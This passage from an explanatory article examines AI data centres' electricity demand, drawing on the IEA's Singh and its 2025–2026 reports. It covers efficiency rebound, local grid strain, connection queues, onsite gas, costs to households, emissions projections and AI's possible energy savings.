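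Efficiency can also increase demand by making AI cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving, and the figures for 2025 are consistent with it. If energy per task fell tenfold while total electricity use in AI-focused centres rose by 50%, the centres would have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. Major AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the increase would have to come from heavier use per person, automated use, or training. This calculation is crude because not all tasks became ten times more efficient, but the rebound would still be large if the true gain were fivefold.

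While chips are scarce, efficiency probably does little to reduce total electricity use. A company that finds a way to answer the same questions with half its servers can use the other half for other work, so they keep drawing power. Efficiency would start to lower the total once companies had more computing capacity than profitable work for it. They would then order fewer chips, and the change would appear in the IEA's model as lower shipments.

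Whether that happens before 2030 depends on what the new data centres are for, and the companies have said little about this. The IEA team judged that running AI models now uses more energy than training them. Text queries use too little electricity to explain this, so most of it must go to other work, such as video, agents, search and recommendation systems, or business software. None of the companies that published figures for a single query has broken down its planned capacity by type of work. Singh's call for more openness from technology companies is especially relevant here, because a breakdown would show how much of the projected growth depends on services people already use and how much on agents that companies only hope to sell.

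## Powering data centres and using AI in the energy system

Singh argues that data centres are mainly a problem for particular places. In his June 2026 interview with The Innovator, he said they use about 1.5% of electricity worldwide but 20–30% in Ireland and Northern Virginia. He wants better management of connection queues, more batteries and more openness from technology companies. He has also discussed the subject in several talks and, with Spencer, in *The relationship between energy and AI is evolving rapidly*, a May 2026 episode of the IEA's podcast.

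### Why the strain is local

Data centres tend to be close together and near cities. According to E4C, Singh told the students in Paris that data centres are typically around 10 km from urban areas, compared with 50 km for factories and 75 km for steel plants. Data centres therefore often need the same power lines and substations as homes and offices.

Spencer and colleagues checked 21 of the largest AI data centre sites in the United States, each designed for 600 MW to 5 GW. They found 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, even though training a model doesn't require a fast connection to its users. Many of these data centres will use far more electricity than the nearby city. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW.

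The students reported that Singh saw powering data centres as a problem of planning and coordination rather than a shortage of energy. That seems right for the world as a whole, but in a place like Northern Virginia, good planning still leaves a wait of several years for power lines and transformers.

### Queues, flexibility and disclosure

Singh called reform of connection queues "vital". A grid operator has to study each project before connecting it, so speculative applications can delay serious ones. Some operators now ask for larger deposits and set deadlines, or give priority to projects that are ready. Others offer "non-firm" connections, which let a data centre join the grid sooner if it agrees to use less electricity when supply is short.

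The IEA's 2025 analysis found that if data centres could reduce their electricity demand during 0.1–1% of the hours in a year, or about 9 to 88 hours, existing electricity systems would have room for all the new data centres projected to 2035. Singh suggested to the students that operators could move computing to off-peak hours or to regions with plenty of renewable power.

The main objection is that idle servers are expensive. If a company spreads the $40,000 per kilowatt cost of an AI data centre over five years, each idle kilowatt costs it about 91 cents an hour. The saving on power is trivial by comparison, since cheap industrial electricity in Texas costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Companies that rent out space often can't see which of their tenants' tasks could wait, and they may owe penalties for interruptions. Faster grid connection is a better incentive than payment, because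 losing 88 hours a year costs much less than opening a year late.

The IEA has since published a separate report, *Powering Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It appears to be the report the IEA had earlier outlined as a set of practical solutions for connecting data centres to grids, covering permits, flexibility, supply chains and cybersecurity. Whether Singh worked on it is unconfirmed.

Grid operators could also plan better if they knew how much electricity data centres would really use. When The Innovator asked about a global standard for reporting energy and water use, Singh said there was a need for "greater transparency and standard setting". He thought public concern might persuade more companies to publish figures, but didn't say who should write the standard or whether it should be compulsory. If reporting is voluntary, companies can choose flattering measures, such as the energy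 used for a short text answer.

### Batteries and small reactors

AI data centres need batteries partly because thousands of chips start and stop work together. In one documented case, power demand from a group of AI servers jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine of the type common at these sites takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting.

Spencer and colleagues project that data centres will have 20–25 GW of batteries for smoothing demand and supporting the grid by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. Singh said these could help the grid "if the incentives are right", by supplying power when demand is highest. The benefit will probably be modest at first. American data centres would have 10–12 GW of these batteries in 2030, compared with more than 90 GW of large batteries connected directly to the grid, and operators will want to keep some charge for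 their own emergencies.

Singh was more cautious about small modular nuclear reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, and expects them only in the 2030s. Technology companies' plans to buy power from them grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year, but most are loose agreements without firm financing, and the first reactors should start around 2030. Companies have firmer contracts for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants, so those plants will probably supply most of data centres' nuclear power this decade.

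### Onsite gas

Singh said that operators prefer a grid connection, but several are bypassing the grid with onsite generation, mostly from natural gas. Developers plan over 100 GW of it, nearly all in the United States. They want to open quickly and need power at all hours. The IEA had made a similar point about steady supply in 2025, saying that sources such as gas would often suit data centres best, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025).

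A few turbines are much less reliable than a grid. A turbine is available 85–95% of the time, while data centres usually aim for at least 99.999%, which allows about five minutes without power a year. In their analysis for the 2026 report, Dallard and Schoenfisch found that an onsite plant needs a capacity 30–70% above the data centre's demand.

Suppose a 1 GW data centre has ten 100 MW turbines that fail independently and are each available 95% of the time. All ten would be available only 60% of the time. With 13 turbines, the site would be short of power for about 27 hours a year, and with 16, for about three minutes. But if all the turbines depend on one gas pipeline, a pipeline failure could stop them all.

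The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, it costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a 1 GW data centre running at 70% of capacity on average, the difference is $740–980 million a year, which is only about 2% of what the data centre cost to build. A developer who expects high profits from AI might be willing to pay that to open a year earlier.

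The stronger objection to onsite gas is that it may not be faster, because the wait for a new turbine is about as long as for many grid connections. Satellite images of sites with 50 GW of planned capacity showed that 75% was still in pre-construction in February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. Some developers also use gas only as a stopgap. The largest project so far, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of turbines and scaled them back when it got a 150 MW grid connection.

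Spencer and colleagues expect 15–27 GW of onsite gas by 2030. Because some turbines would be spares, this would meet 9–20 GW of demand. In the United States, onsite projects would cover 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity. Their estimate is far below the 100 GW of announced plans, which seems reasonable because builders had finished only about 5% of the capacity in the satellite study.

Renewables could also supply much of a data centre's power. Singh gave the students an example from Virginia in which wind, solar and batteries met about 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour, with the grid supplying the rest. The 2025 analysis found that such a mix could compete on cost with the usual arrangement, in which a company buys enough renewable electricity to match its annual use. Under that arrangement, a data centre may still run on gas or coal at night. Google and Microsoft aim to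 match their use hourly by 2030, but Singh said such efforts were still very small. The last 20% of demand is also the hardest to meet with renewables, because it includes long periods with little wind or sun.

### Who pays for the new power stations and lines

In the interview, Singh mentioned affordability only as one reason why communities resist data centres. The IEA's 2026 report covers the issue more fully. Brieuc Nerincx and Hans-Kristian Ringkjob, who led its analysis of electricity prices, found that data centres can push prices up or down.

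A large part of an electricity system's cost is fixed. If a region spends $2 billion a year on power stations and lines and sells 40 TWh, fixed costs add $50 to each megawatt-hour. If new data centres buy another 4 TWh and the system has room for them, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $45. If the region has to spend an extra $400 million a year to supply them, it rises to about $55. Prices can also rise in the short run if operators have to use more expensive power stations.

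Data centres use electricity steadily, with average demand at 75–90% of their peak, which helps spread fixed costs. But they often reserve more grid capacity than they use. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, found that the largest type of data centre used 75% of its grid capacity on average, and smaller shared ones only 57%. Utilities may therefore build lines and power stations that stay partly idle.

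The best evidence of higher prices comes from PJM, the organisation that runs the grid in Northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years. Prices in its two latest auctions reached the legal maximum, and the market's independent monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key cause. Slow connections for new power stations and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit also raised prices. Because the auctions rely on forecasts, customers may pay for power supply meant for data centres that are never built.

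The outlook in Texas is more reassuring. In March 2026, prices for electricity to be delivered in later years were fairly flat through 2030, despite the enormous connection queue. Traders seemed to expect that supply would keep up or that many of the proposed data centres would never open. Between 2019 and 2024, American states with faster growth in electricity demand generally didn't have larger price increases. But statewide averages can hide local problems, and most of that period came before the current rush to build AI data centres.

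The risk to households therefore seems greatest where supply is already tight, as in PJM. It also depends on who pays the costs that data centres cause. Regulators or utilities in 24 American states have approved or proposed protections such as deposits, minimum bills and fees for closing early. Virginia will have a special rate for large users from January 2027. But few states require data centres to cover all their costs to the system, and Georgia's legislators dropped a proposal to stop utilities passing those costs on to other customers. Several technology companies signed a federal pledge to protect households, but it is voluntary.

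### Reconciling the emissions figures

Singh told The Innovator that data centres' emissions would double by 2030, while the 2026 report projects that they will double by 2035. Coverage of the *World Energy Outlook 2026* gives a smaller increase of 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026; Common Dreams, 2026). Singh gave a higher figure in *The Energy and AI Nexus* (2026), the slides he presented in May at a symposium of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union.

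| Source | Projection | Starting point | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Star, on the 2025 report | 300 million tonnes in 2035 | 180 million tonnes, apparently in 2024 | Electricity use |
| Spencer and colleagues, April 2026 | Double, to about 350 million tonnes in 2035 | Not stated | Emissions "associated with data centres" |
| Singh, May 2026 | Up to 500 million tonnes in 2035 | Not stated | Electricity use |
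| The Innovator, June 2026 | Double by 2030 | Not stated | Onsite and grid electricity |
| Kitson, November 2026 | 70% higher by 2030 | Not stated | Not stated |

The two figures for 2030 may differ because Singh's starts from 2024 and the *Outlook*'s from 2025. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If emissions per unit of electricity stayed the same, their emissions rose from 180 million tonnes to about 210 million. A 70% increase from there gives 357 million tonnes, almost exactly double the 2024 figure.

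The projected fuel mix gives a similar result. Spencer and colleagues expect data centres to get about 340 TWh from gas and around 200 TWh from coal in 2030. At typical emission rates for such plants, that would produce roughly 320–360 million tonnes, close to the 350 million tonnes projected for 2035. For emissions to stay level while electricity use grew by a quarter, emissions per unit of electricity would have to fall by about a fifth. Singh may instead have meant 2035.

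The slides' figure of 500 million tonnes probably comes from the Lift-Off Case in the 2025 report, since the slides have a 2025 copyright notice and the figure is far above that report's central projection of 300 million. The central projection has since risen to 350 million, although the electricity projection for 2035 hardly changed, so the team presumably now expects data centres to use more gas. None of these figures clearly includes emissions from making chips or constructing buildings.

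The sources of power differ by region. According to Kitson, by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union. Common Dreams presented the increase as a threat to the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Even 350 million tonnes is less than 1% of the world's current emissions, but it makes that goal harder to reach because total emissions have to fall.

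### Could AI save more than it uses?

Singh's slides suggest that AI could cut more emissions than data centres cause. Spencer and colleagues estimate that wide use of existing AI tools could save 13.5 exajoules of energy in 2035, or about 3% of final energy consumption. An exajoule is about 278 TWh, so the saving is roughly three times the electricity that data centres would use that year in the Base Case. AI already adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 European buildings when the grid is under stress, which can reduce demand by 2 GW.

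Singh told the students that AI could cut emissions by up to three times the 500 million tonnes from data centres. AI would therefore need to achieve only a third of that maximum to offset data centres' emissions, or less than a quarter if they emit 350 million tonnes.

Companies may not achieve even that. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reported that technology firms and investors were promoting AI as a key to solving the climate crisis while the energy sector was adopting it too slowly. The 2026 report supports this criticism. Most successes so far are individual projects, and energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under open data policies. Many utilities earn a regulated return on what they invest in equipment, which gives them a reason to prefer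 new power lines to software that makes better use of old ones.

Singh also warned that a rebound in consumption could offset part of the gains. The 2026 report separately estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which alone could cancel out the 3% saving. AI can also help companies find and produce oil and gas.

Another objection is that the AI systems that save energy are mostly different from the ones that use so much of it. Many commercial tools for buildings and grids rely on older, simpler methods, and specialised models typically use a tiny fraction of the energy of the largest general-purpose ones. The world could therefore have many of the savings without most of the new data centres. Some techniques carry over, and researchers now use the design behind chatbots to predict the properties of materials. Still, the possible savings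 are a better argument for using AI in the energy sector than for accepting the emissions of data centres in general.

Singh made a more specific case for using AI in India's power sector at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Solar and wind power vary with the weather, and India will have much more of both by the end of the decade. Metro Vaartha's *Integration of AI can help manage complexities in power sector* quoted him as saying that better forecasts were critical for the country, including minute-by-minute tracking and data on local cloud cover. One AI forecasting service already helps Indian solar companies avoid penalties for inaccurate predictions. Better forecasts could also let grid operators keep fewer coal plants on standby, which would contribute to the cleaner air he called for in his book.

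Singh's published interviews and talks on AI deal with energy and the environment, and he doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about other risks from AI.
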